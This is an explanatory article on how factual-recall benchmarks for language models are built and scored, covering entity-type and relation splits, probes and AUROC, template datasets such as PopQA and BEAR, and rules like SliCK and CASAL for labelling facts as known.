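# Measuring what language models know: in-domain and out-of-domain entity splits in factual-recall tests

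## What factual-recall tests measure, and what it means to hold entities out

A factual-recall test measures how many facts about named things a language model can state without looking anything up. The tester asks the model short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks the answers against a database. Models pick up most of these facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text.

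Language models give fluent answers even about entities on which they have stored no facts. Many researchers therefore want to know whether a model's internal state differs when it has stored facts about an entity and when it has not, and whether training can get it to answer "I don't know" when it has none. They usually work with a handful of categories, so their findings may not apply to others. To check, they might fit a detector on athletes and hold out cities for testing. This design is sensible, but its results are easy to misread because readers can confuse a category the detector was not fitted on with entities missing from the language model's own training data.

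### Turning facts into questions

An entity is a named thing that a question is about, such as Warsaw or LeBron James. Its entity type is the category it belongs to, such as city or athlete. A relation is a kind of fact, such as "capital" or "place of birth". A complete fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) defines factual knowledge in terms of these triples and introduces PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. PopQA uses triples from 16 relations and has a template for each relation, which is a fixed question with a slot for the subject. "What is the capital of ...?" works for any country, so a few templates yield thousands of questions.

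In closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), the model gets only the question, with no documents or search, so the answer has to come from its parameters. A model can miss many answers that were in its pretraining text. *NanoKnow* (2026) studies nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text researchers can search. Every version became much more accurate when the experimenters gave it a passage from that text containing the answer.

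### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is, loosely, a confident answer that the model has no basis for. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and the choice affects test results. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. One example is a request to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A model that praises the store's collection of novels is hallucinating. If a model's training data ended in September 2023, naming Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is not a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but consistent with that data.

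Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use a simpler rule and count any incorrect answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, first sort questions by whether the model can answer them, then define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model wrongly attempts. An error on a fact the model normally gets right would therefore count as a hallucination for Seo and colleagues but would not enter the CASAL paper's rate.

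*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Its plainest form is "I don't know." Models also refuse for safety reasons, which have little to do with recall, so Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, count only what they call knowledge refusal, where the model gives a lack of information as its reason. They asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, about a basketball player named Wilson Brown, and it refused. This was the right response because Brown is a fabricated entity, so no true answer exists.

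### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). In a typical case, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (*Toward a Gricean Retreat*, 2026) took the activation at the last piece of a name (for example, the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper's) and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the name was real or invented.

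A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information. The Gricean study supports this caution, because its probes told real names from invented ones quite reliably, yet the same models still preferred specific completions for the invented names, where a vague one would have been safer.

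The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

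AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, not on where the cut-off is set. A probe fitted on athletes could rank cities perfectly and still score every city, famous or obscure, above the athlete cut-off. Its AUROC on cities would be 1.0, but it would be useless for detecting unfamiliar cities until someone moved the cut-off.

### Why a random split is not enough

Researchers divide the questions into a training part, for fitting the probe, and a test part, for scoring it, because a probe can memorise the examples it was fitted to. For LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier with that many inputs can separate 4,097 examples in general position whatever their labels, even random ones.

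The easiest way to divide them is at random. A random split reveals whether a probe has memorised individual questions, but not whether it has learned a pattern tied to a category, because both parts contain the same categories in about the same proportions.

Some invented numbers show how bad this can get. A model answers 90 of 100 questions about capitals correctly, but only 10 of 100 about the authors of books. Take a probe that detects nothing except whether the question is about a capital, and gives those questions a 1 and all others a 0. A random correct answer is about a capital with probability 0.9, and a random incorrect answer is about an author with probability 0.9. The correct one therefore wins outright with probability 0.81. Ties have probability 0.18 and count half, so

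AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

Many researchers would be pleased with that score, but the probe has no information about any single fact. On a test with only birthplace questions, it would give every question a 0, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

In real question sets, answers are easier to guess for some relations than for others. According to *When Not to Trust Language Models*, models can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and for questions about colour they tend to give a common answer such as red. Accuracy therefore differs between relations for reasons that have little to do with stored facts.

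Seo and colleagues measured how far this inflates published results. They used ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 questions in 31 categories (one is "field of work"). LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on these questions tends towards 0 or 1 depending on the category. They trained two classifiers to predict whether LLaMA would answer correctly. One was an ordinary probe on LLaMA's activations. The other was built on sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and its only input was the question. Both were trained on 15 of the categories and tested on either the same 15 or the other 16.

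| Predictor of LLaMA-3-8B's correctness | Test on the same categories | Test on held-out categories |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider that sees only the question | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on LLaMA's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |

When the test categories also appeared in training, the probe beat the question-only text encoder by just 0.06 AUROC, so most of its success was achievable from the question text alone. With categories held out, both scores were much lower, but the probe's lead about doubled to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the contribution of the model's own state. That estimate is rough because AUROC values aren't additive and the encoder may carry some information about which names are famous, in which case part of its score reflects more than category patterns. Still, these problems don't easily explain the encoder's drop from 0.826 to 0.576. The lower score remains above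 chance, so holding out categories removes most of the question-side cues, but not all.

The same paper illustrates the practical problem with Abraham Lincoln. A model may be weak on history in general but still recall many facts about Lincoln. A predictor that relies on category will still flag the Lincoln question as unknown.

In some benchmarks, a question's wording is nearly enough to predict its label. SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what a model has stored. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that weighted word counts alone separate SelfAware's two classes with a score of 0.94, so a probe that also scores 0.94 there shows very little about the model.

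The remedy is to split by group, keeping whole entity types or relations out of the data used for fitting. Scores usually fall when researchers do this or switch datasets. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) write in *When Answers Stray from Questions* that probes that use the answer alone often degrade sharply under such a shift. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same in a classifier fitted to one dataset and tested on another.

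### Domain and familiarity are different things

Whether an entity is "in-domain" or "out-of-domain" (many papers say "out-of-distribution") depends on the data that researchers used to fit a probe or fine-tune a model. If they used athletes, then athletes are in-domain and cities are out-of-domain. If they refit the probe on cities instead, the labels swap.

Whether an entity is "familiar" or "unfamiliar" to a model depends on the pretraining text, so it doesn't change with how researchers split entities to train and test a probe. Where the pretraining text is public, researchers can check familiarity by counting how often each name appears. Srinivas and colleagues did this for the Pythia models. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. Where the text is not public, researchers need a proxy, such as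 the Wikipedia page views included in PopQA.

Combining the two distinctions gives four cases. The table below follows the design of *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), which tests a family of Polish language models on famous, obscure and fabricated entities of several types. The obscure place, Benedict, comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). When asked where Benedict is, PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, never produced the expected answer, Hubbard County.

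| For a probe fitted on athletes and tested on cities | In-domain (athletes) | Out-of-domain (cities and villages) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | Robert Lewandowski, footballer | Warsaw |
| Unfamiliar to the model | Allan Peiper, cyclist | Benedict, in Hubbard County |

The Warsaw cell confuses people because Warsaw is out-of-domain for this probe, yet hardly any city appears more often in a Polish model's training data. Peiper is in-domain, but the model may have learned nothing about him. The bottom row therefore depends on which model is being tested. Peiper rode the Tour de France five times, so a large current model may well have learned about him even if a small one has not.

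The probe has to distinguish the top row from the bottom row. It is fitted on the left column only, and the out-of-domain test measures whether it can make the same distinction in the right column. A fair test needs examples from both cells on the right. If the test set contained only obscure villages, AUROC could not be computed, and a drop in plain accuracy could come from either the change of entity type or the obscurity of the places.

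A model can be familiar with an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. As *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) points out, a model may recognise someone through one fact but score zero on a question about another because it cannot recall the answer. Brzezinka asked the Bielik models who 42 famous Polish athletes are, five times per athlete. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, got all five answers right for only 19 athletes, under a strict marking scheme that also penalised answers cut off by the length limit. A fact therefore counts as known only if the model can produce it when asked, under a stated rule for how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed.

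### What the splits are for

Researchers use these splits to answer three questions.

Researchers can hold out some relations to test whether damage from fine-tuning spreads to other kinds of facts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which may contain facts absent from the model's pretraining data. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions from 12 relations, varied the share of facts it could not already produce, and kept 7 other relations for a separate test. If accuracy also falls on those 7, interference among facts of the same kind cannot fully explain the damage, and fine-tuning must have changed something broader about how the model answers.

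Two studies examine whether an internal signal of familiarity carries over from one entity type to another. Ferrando and colleagues look inside Gemma 2 for signals that respond to unfamiliar names across basketball players, films, cities and songs. Brzezinka fits a probe on one type and tests it on the others. If the probe works on the other types, that would suggest the model marks familiarity in much the same way for all of them. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the wording of the question often changes along with the type.

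Yang and colleagues train a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer, then test it on data from outside the training set. Wen and colleagues surveyed the field and found that researchers disagree about whether learned refusal carries over to new domains. One group had argued that refusal is a skill independent of the task, while another had found that models trained to abstain struggled to do so across domains. A model trained to refuse on athletes can make two kinds of error on places: it can invent a location for Benedict, or decline to say which country Warsaw is in. If a study reports only the inventions, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

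## Building questions from entity types and relation templates

To hold out cities or birthplaces, test builders must first decide which entities are cities and which questions ask about birthplaces. Most factual-recall tests take both classifications from Wikidata, a free online database that stores facts as triples and gives every relation an ID (P19 is place of birth, P50 is author). Builders then make many small choices as they turn triples into questions, and these choices can change a model's score by tens of percentage points even if its stored knowledge stays the same.

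The triple (Dan Wickline, place of birth, Norwalk, California) shows where choices arise in building a question. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) use it as an example in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, which presents FACT-Bench, their 20,000-question test.

### From database record to scored answer

The first choice is the entity type. The database already labels Wickline as a person and Norwalk as a place. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses DBpedia, a similar database, and assigns each relation the entity types that occur most often in its triples. For "birthPlace", the subject type is Person and the object type is Place.

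Some relations apply to many entity types. Wikidata's "country" relation applies to events, ships, websites and much else, so holding it out does not hold out any single entity type. A relation's objects can also be unexpected. *Complex Sequential Question Answering* (2018) describes a template about what "outflows from the lake", which generally works well but not for Dal Lake, where Wikidata lists evaporation as an outflow.

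Yuan and colleagues then filtered the triples, keeping one only if its subject had a Wikipedia article and its object appeared in that article. They assumed that all the models they tested had trained on Wikipedia, so each remaining fact was probably in every model's training data. They dropped subjects with brackets in their article titles, because Wikipedia uses brackets to tell namesakes apart. They also chose relations that usually have one answer, so they included "doctoral advisor" but excluded "student of", because a person can have many teachers.

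The next step is to turn the triple into a question. The birthplace template in EntityQuestions, an older dataset, gives "Where was Dan Wickline born?" PopQA's gives "In what city was Dan Wickline born?" Yuan and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the questions instead of using templates, and they recommend the version "What city and state was Dan Wickline born in?" "California" correctly answers the first question but only partly answers the other two.

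The last steps are to collect acceptable answers and grade the output. FACT-Bench adds the aliases that Wikidata lists for an answer. It then applies three measures. Exact match requires the output to equal an accepted answer. "Contains" requires an accepted answer to appear somewhere in the output. F1 measures word overlap: if P is the share of the output's words that are in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that are in the output, then

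F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "Dan Wickline was born in Norwalk, California", P is 2/7 and R is 1, so F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. Here is how four possible outputs would score, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Model's output | Exact match | F1 | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwalk, California | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Dan Wickline was born in Norwalk, California | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| California | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
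| Los Angeles, not far from Norwalk, California | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |

The second output is right and the fourth is wrong, yet all three measures give them identical scores. F1 also ranks the vague "California" above the correct sentence.

Yuan and colleagues tested MPT-7B, an open model, with no solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 3.5% on exact match and 30.4% on "contains". With one solved example, it scored 28.9% and 29.9%. The example had taught the model to answer briefly, and exact match had mostly been measuring whether its answers were brief.

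Many researchers now have a second language model grade the answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models store facts that they fail to state, checked such a judge against 1,080 hand-labelled answers. On questions about spouses, exact match accepted only about 20% of the correct answers. The judge accepted all of them, and 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. It did worst on questions about manufacturers, where 91% of the answers it accepted were correct. A judge this accurate is much better than string matching, but it still puts some wrong answers in the "known" group.

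### Five datasets, 2019 to 2024

The template approach goes back to LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced for models such as BERT that fill in a hidden word. LAMA uses cloze sentences, which have a blank where the answer belongs, such as "Dante was born in ___." Its largest part covers 41 Wikidata relations, with one handwritten template each and at most 1,000 facts per relation.

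LAMA accepts only answers that are a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. This rules out many ordinary names. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that one version of BERT splits 32% of the names of UN member countries into several tokens, so a single-token test for that model could not use those countries as answers.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions to test search systems that fetch passages for a question (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021). Other researchers later used it without the passages for closed-book tests. The dataset has full questions instead of cloze sentences and covers 24 relations, with up to 1,000 facts each. Sciavolino and colleagues required more than 2,000 available triples per relation and left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender.

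PopQA's main addition was control over popularity. A plain random sample of Wikidata consists mostly of obscure entities, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* favours subjects whose names turn up more often in a sample of web text. If f is that frequency and R is a random number between 0 and 1, a triple enters the dataset only if f > exp(8R − 6). Solving for R gives the chance of inclusion:

P(include) = (ln f + 6) / 8, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

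A tenfold rise in frequency therefore adds ln(10)/8, or about 29 percentage points, to a triple's chance of being sampled, until that chance reaches 100%. The builders stopped sampling a relation once it had 2,000 triples. A model's accuracy on PopQA is an average over a deliberately chosen mix of famous and obscure subjects, so a different mix would give a different figure.

WikiFact is part of HELM, a broad suite of tests described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). It expanded the number of relations tested to 86. Each prompt includes five solved examples, and any alias of the answer counts as correct.

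FACT-Bench covers 134 relations (called properties in Wikidata) in 20 domains such as finance and travel. Of these relations, 22 have dates as answers and another 22 have numbers. Half the questions in each domain concern popular subjects and half concern obscure ones, which let Yuan and colleagues compare the effects of domain and popularity. They also checked 2,000 questions by hand and found that 201 were ambiguous or unsupported by Wikipedia. A perfect model would therefore score only about 90% on the unchecked questions, an estimate that few other datasets include.

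| Dataset | Relations | Form of question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, main part (2019) | 41 | Cloze sentence, one template per relation | The expected token ranks first |
| EntityQuestions (2021) | 24 | Question, one template per relation | Originally, finding a passage with the answer; now a match or a judge's verdict |
| PopQA (2022) | 16 | Question, one template per relation | Output contains any object Wikidata lists |
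| WikiFact (2022) | 86 | Prompt with five solved examples | Any alias, among the model's top K answers |
| FACT-Bench (2024) | 134 | Question written by a language model | Exact match, F1 or "contains", with aliases |

Researchers rarely use these sets unchanged today. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 on a filtered version of EntityQuestions with four relations. Others use BEAR, a successor to LAMA. Both sets address faults in the older designs.

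### How construction distorts the score

Some questions have several correct answers. Wiland and colleagues give the example "Germany shares a border with ___", where LAMA gives Poland as the answer and marks Denmark wrong. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid answers from the ranking before scoring, but this can work only for answers the dataset lists. Accepting every answer listed in Wikidata, as PopQA does, has the same weakness. For instance, Wikidata often lists only an object's main materials, so a model that names a minor one gets no credit.

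Questions that don't specify a level of detail are harder to fix. "Where is X located?" can be answered with a street, a city or a country, and the database usually holds only one of them. In LAMA, the expected answer to where *The Sharon Cuneta Show* was created is the Philippines, so BERT got no credit for its first choice, Manila, the country's capital. Adding aliases doesn't help because Manila is not another name for the Philippines.

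Using a single wording per relation can also underestimate a model's knowledge. When Wiland and colleagues replaced a template about a country's "capital" with one about its "governmental seat", BERT's accuracy fell by about 80%. Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop. Llama 2, a newer and larger model, showed no such drop. The PopQA study also found its results fairly robust to the choice of template.

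Wording probably matters less for recent models than it did for BERT, but the rest of the prompt can still have large effects. In HELM, one prompt format gave a model from Anthropic 67.3% on a reading test but cut BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. Because scores depend on the prompt, Petroni and colleagues called theirs a lower bound on what a model knows.

Small or lopsided answer sets, by contrast, raise scores because they make guessing easier. In LAMA, Antarctica is the correct answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, because Wikidata contains many small Antarctic islands. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% across LAMA's 41 relations, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large.

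An entity's name can also contain the answer. Apple makes the Apple Watch, and EntityQuestions includes a question about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. BERT did very well on LAMA's manufacturer questions but much worse on BEAR's, which leave out such names.

In studies of familiarity, guessing can corrupt the labels used to train a probe as well as inflate the model's score. Suppose a model saw no text about Umber Island, a small island near Antarctica, in training, but answers "Antarctica" because that is a reasonable guess for an obscure island. The researcher will label the fact as known and fit the probe to a false label. If the held-out relations are harder to guess than the training relations, the share of false labels will differ between the two sets, and that difference alone may explain a drop in the probe's score.

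### Why only four relations survived

*Inside-Out* assessed whether each of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions was hard to guess and well defined. A relation is hard to guess if its answers come from a large set and a model cannot do well by naming common ones. It is well defined if each question has one specific answer at a clear level of detail.

"What is the capital of X?" fails the first test because there are only about 200 national capitals, whereas a spouse could be any of billions of people. "What kind of work does X do?" also fails the first test because some professions are very common. "Who owns X?" fails the second test because the owner might be a person or a company.

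| | Well defined | Not well defined |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess | 5 relations: spouse, child, author, record label, manufacturer | 12 relations, including place of birth, headquarters, owner, founder |
| Easy to guess | 7 relations, including capital, country, profession, musical genre | None |

Five relations pass both tests. *Inside-Out* left out "child" because a model that knows who someone's children are often knows the spouse as well, and because its experiments, with 1,000 sampled answers per question, were expensive. That leaves these four templates:

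- Who is X married to?
- Who is the author of X?
- What music label is X represented by?
- Which company is X produced by?

The study then removed questions with more than one listed answer and questions that contained their own answer.

The two criteria conflict for questions about places. "Where is X located?" is vague, though its answer is hard to guess. Asking for the country removes the vagueness but gives the model a short list to guess from. A question about Dan Wickline's birthplace has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues ask for a city and state, a compromise that suits people born in the United States better than others.

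The strict filter therefore suits studies that need clean labels better than studies that need many entity types. The subjects of the four relations that pass it are people, written works, musicians and products. None is a city or a country, so a researcher who wants to fit a probe on athletes and test it on cities has to use weaker relations or write new ones.

*Thinking to Recall* drew 250 questions from each of the four relations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers. As the paper points out, templates are worth keeping because their plain wording makes a wrong answer more likely to come from failed recall than from misreading.

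### Ranking answers instead of generating them

BEAR avoids most of the grading problem by never asking the model to write anything. For each fact, it fills the template with the correct answer and with a set of wrong ones, then checks which complete sentence the model finds most probable. The score of a sentence is its log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

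log p(sentence) = Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens).

Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Uganda. "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2. The same sentence scores −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires. Kampala scores highest, so the model is marked correct. The method works for answers of any length and can compare models like BERT with models that generate text, although BERT's score is an approximation computed by hiding tokens in turn.

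A model that knows nothing about Uganda will still rank some city first, perhaps only because that city's name is common in text. BEAR therefore balances the answers so that each one is correct equally often within a relation, and a model gains no advantage by always favouring the same answer. It has 7,731 facts from 60 relations, most of which have about 23 options per question. Random guessing scores 4.7%, and the best of the 22 models in the original study, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.9%.

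Wiland and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of the 234 relations they started with. They dropped "residence" because people move, so the relation would favour models trained on text from the same period as the database.

A high BEAR score doesn't show that a model would give the answer when asked, because picking Kampala from a list is easier than producing it. The model also can't abstain, since one sentence always ranks first. BEAR can therefore help compare how much models have stored, but it can't measure hallucination or learned refusal.

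### Several wordings, and facts without templates

BEAR has three templates per relation and averages the scores. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used five and measured confidence by the agreement between them. They first converted the sentence scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In the Uganda example, Kampala gets about 0.65. If the model picked Kampala with that probability on four of the five templates and Thimphu on the fifth, the averaged confidence in Kampala would be 4 × 0.65 / 5 = 0.52.

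Averaging across wordings made confidence more accurate for most of the models. For Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11 percentage points with one wording to 3 with five. But using more wordings multiplies the computation required. For this reason, *Inside-Out* used only one wording in its experiments, although it defines knowledge of a fact over all paraphrases of a question.

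Test designers can also start from documents or realistic questions instead of triples. A small part of LAMA, released in 2019, used 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues rewrote "Who developed the theory of relativity?" as a sentence with a blank at the end.

*Thinking to Recall* used EntityQuestions alongside SimpleQA-Verified, a current, corrected set of 1,000 realistic questions. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 46% of the EntityQuestions items but only 21% of the SimpleQA-Verified ones. The gap may come partly from more obscure facts and partly from more complicated wording, but the two scores alone cannot show how much each contributes.

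Naturally written questions are closer to what people ask, but they are hard to split by relation. According to the PopQA paper, questions in Natural Questions, an earlier set, vary so much in form that it is often hard to tell which relation each one asks about. A researcher who wants to hold out "place of birth" would first have to find all the birthplace questions, and any they missed would leak into the training data. In a set built from triples, every question is already labeled with its relation, which is a large part of why researchers still use templates.

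## Deciding which facts a model already knows

A database such as Wikidata supplies the correct answer to each question, but it can't show whether a particular model knows that answer. Researchers need to label each fact as known or unknown to the model before they can fit a probe to predict that label or choose the questions on which the model should learn to abstain. Most do this by asking the model the same question many times and counting the correct answers. The count depends on how they ask the question, and researchers disagree about how many correct answers are enough to label a fact as known. A model can also answer incorrectly every time even though it has stored the fact.

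### SliCK: one correct answer is enough

Gekhman and colleagues needed to label which facts were new to PaLM 2-S and which it already had for their fine-tuning study. Their procedure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), estimates P(correct), the probability that the model gives the right answer when asked.

A model's answer depends on the prompt and on randomness as well as on stored knowledge. PaLM 2-S was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. To show it the expected format, Gekhman and colleagues put four solved questions of the same relation before the real one (a "4-shot" prompt), and they found that the choice of those four could change the answer. At temperature 0, or greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt yields one fixed answer. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less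 probable tokens, so its answers vary.

SliCK therefore varies both. For each question, the experimenters:

1. draw 10 random sets of four solved examples, which gives 10 prompts;
2. take the greedy answer to each prompt, for 10 answers in all;
3. sample 16 more answers to each prompt at temperature 0.5, for 160 in all.

They then compute two estimates:

P(correct, T = 0) = correct greedy answers / 10

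P(correct, T = 0.5) = correct sampled answers / 160

These two numbers sort every question into one of four categories. The shares are for PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions.

| Category | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
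| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The first three categories make up "Known". For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included film director and actor, and the samples included musician and journalist. Gekhman and colleagues reason that if a model ever produces the right answer, it must have some association with the fact.

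That reasoning is weaker where answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model has no idea which country a village is in and picks one of 200 countries at random each time. The chance that at least one of 160 samples is right is

1 − (199/200)^160 = 0.55,

so more than half of such villages would count as Known. Real models don't guess this evenly, but the results do lean the way one would expect. SliCK labelled 95% of the "Which country is X located in?" questions as Known, compared with 47% of "Where was X born?" Models probably do store more countries than birthplaces, so guessing can't account for the whole difference.

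The Unknown label is more trustworthy. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S in several ways, it never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Using fewer than 10 prompts let more answerable questions into the category. Some errors remain because they graded by exact match. Of 100 answers that failed the match, 10 were paraphrases or gave a different level of detail.

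The procedure is expensive. It takes 170 answers per question, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

### CASAL: at least seven out of ten

Yang and colleagues use a stricter rule that takes less compute in CASAL, their method for training a model to abstain. They sample 10 answers per question at temperature 0.7. They count a question as known if at least 7 answers are right and unknown if at least 7 are wrong. They drop questions with 4, 5 or 6 right answers.

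The table below applies both standards to the same ten answers, although SliCK itself would collect 170.

| Correct answers out of 10 | One correct answer is enough (SliCK) | At least 7 must agree (CASAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1 to 3 | Known | Unknown |
| 4 to 6 | Known | Dropped |
| 7 to 10 | Known | Known |

A question the model answers correctly once in ten tries is therefore known under the first rule and unknown under the second. Small samples don't explain this difference. If the model has a constant 10% chance of answering correctly, SliCK's 160 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, while CASAL, with ten samples, will label the question "unknown" about 99% of the time.

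Other papers use different criteria. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which tests recall of codes for biomedical terms, credits a model with latent knowledge if at least 1 of 50 samples is right. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) counts knowledge as mastered when accuracy reaches about 80% and the answers are stable. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives each question a graded score instead of using a cut-off.

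### What the choice of rule does to later results

The two rules suit different experiments. Gekhman and colleagues wanted their Unknown examples to contain new facts, so they counted facts the model recalled only some of the time as Known. Yang and colleagues counted such facts as unknown because they wanted a model that answers only when it is consistently right.

Each choice has a drawback. A model trained to abstain only on SliCK's Unknown questions would still try to name Scott McGrew's occupation, and would usually get it wrong. A model trained on CASAL's labels learns to decline some questions that it would have answered correctly up to 30% of the time.

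The labels also affect the scores. CASAL's hallucination rate counts every attempt to answer a question labelled unknown, so even a correct answer raises the rate. Yang and colleagues report very low accuracy on the unknown group before training, so the effect on the average is probably small, but a study with more borderline questions would have to account for it.

Dropping the middle group makes a probe's task easier because it removes the questions that the model answers inconsistently. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues' counts imply that they dropped about 3% of the questions about players, films, cities and songs in the set they took from Ferrando and colleagues, 5% of PopQA and 7% of TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. These shares are small, but they differ by relation. In PopQA, the rule removed 13% of the questions about religion and under 2% of those about birthplaces.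 Holding out religion would therefore test the probe on a more heavily filtered set than holding out birthplaces, and the filtering could cause part of any difference in AUROC.

### Facts a model stores but does not say

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* distinguishes facts a model doesn't generate from facts it doesn't know, but treats them as the same for training purposes. SliCK and CASAL make the same simplification. *Inside-Out* tests how often a model knows a fact it doesn't generate.

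The study defines knowledge by how the model ranks answers, not by what it generates. For each question, its measure, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher, much like an AUROC for a single question. External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the activations that the question and answer produce. If the probe's K is clearly higher than that of every external method, the study concludes that the model has hidden knowledge.

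One of its examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked only three of them correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. In 1,000 samples, the model sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

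The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from four relations. For each question, the experimenters sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% higher for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give that answer a generation probability below 0.01. Both SliCK and CASAL would label these facts unknown. Chance could explain some of these rankings, particularly where the model produced few different wrong answers to rank against the correct one.

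Researchers disagree about how hidden this knowledge is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of it is already visible in the output scores. The study asked models whether a proposed answer was valid and measured how far the score for "yes" exceeded the score for "no". That margin separated valid answers from invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe raised this score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The study also warns that rough automatic labels can create a false probe signal, which can survive tests on new data.

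*Inside-Out* partly agrees, since asking for "True" was its best external method in every setting. The remaining disagreement is whether the knowledge can be read only from the activations. Under either result, a model can know facts it fails to state, because a yes-or-no question can also reveal knowledge that open-ended answers do not.

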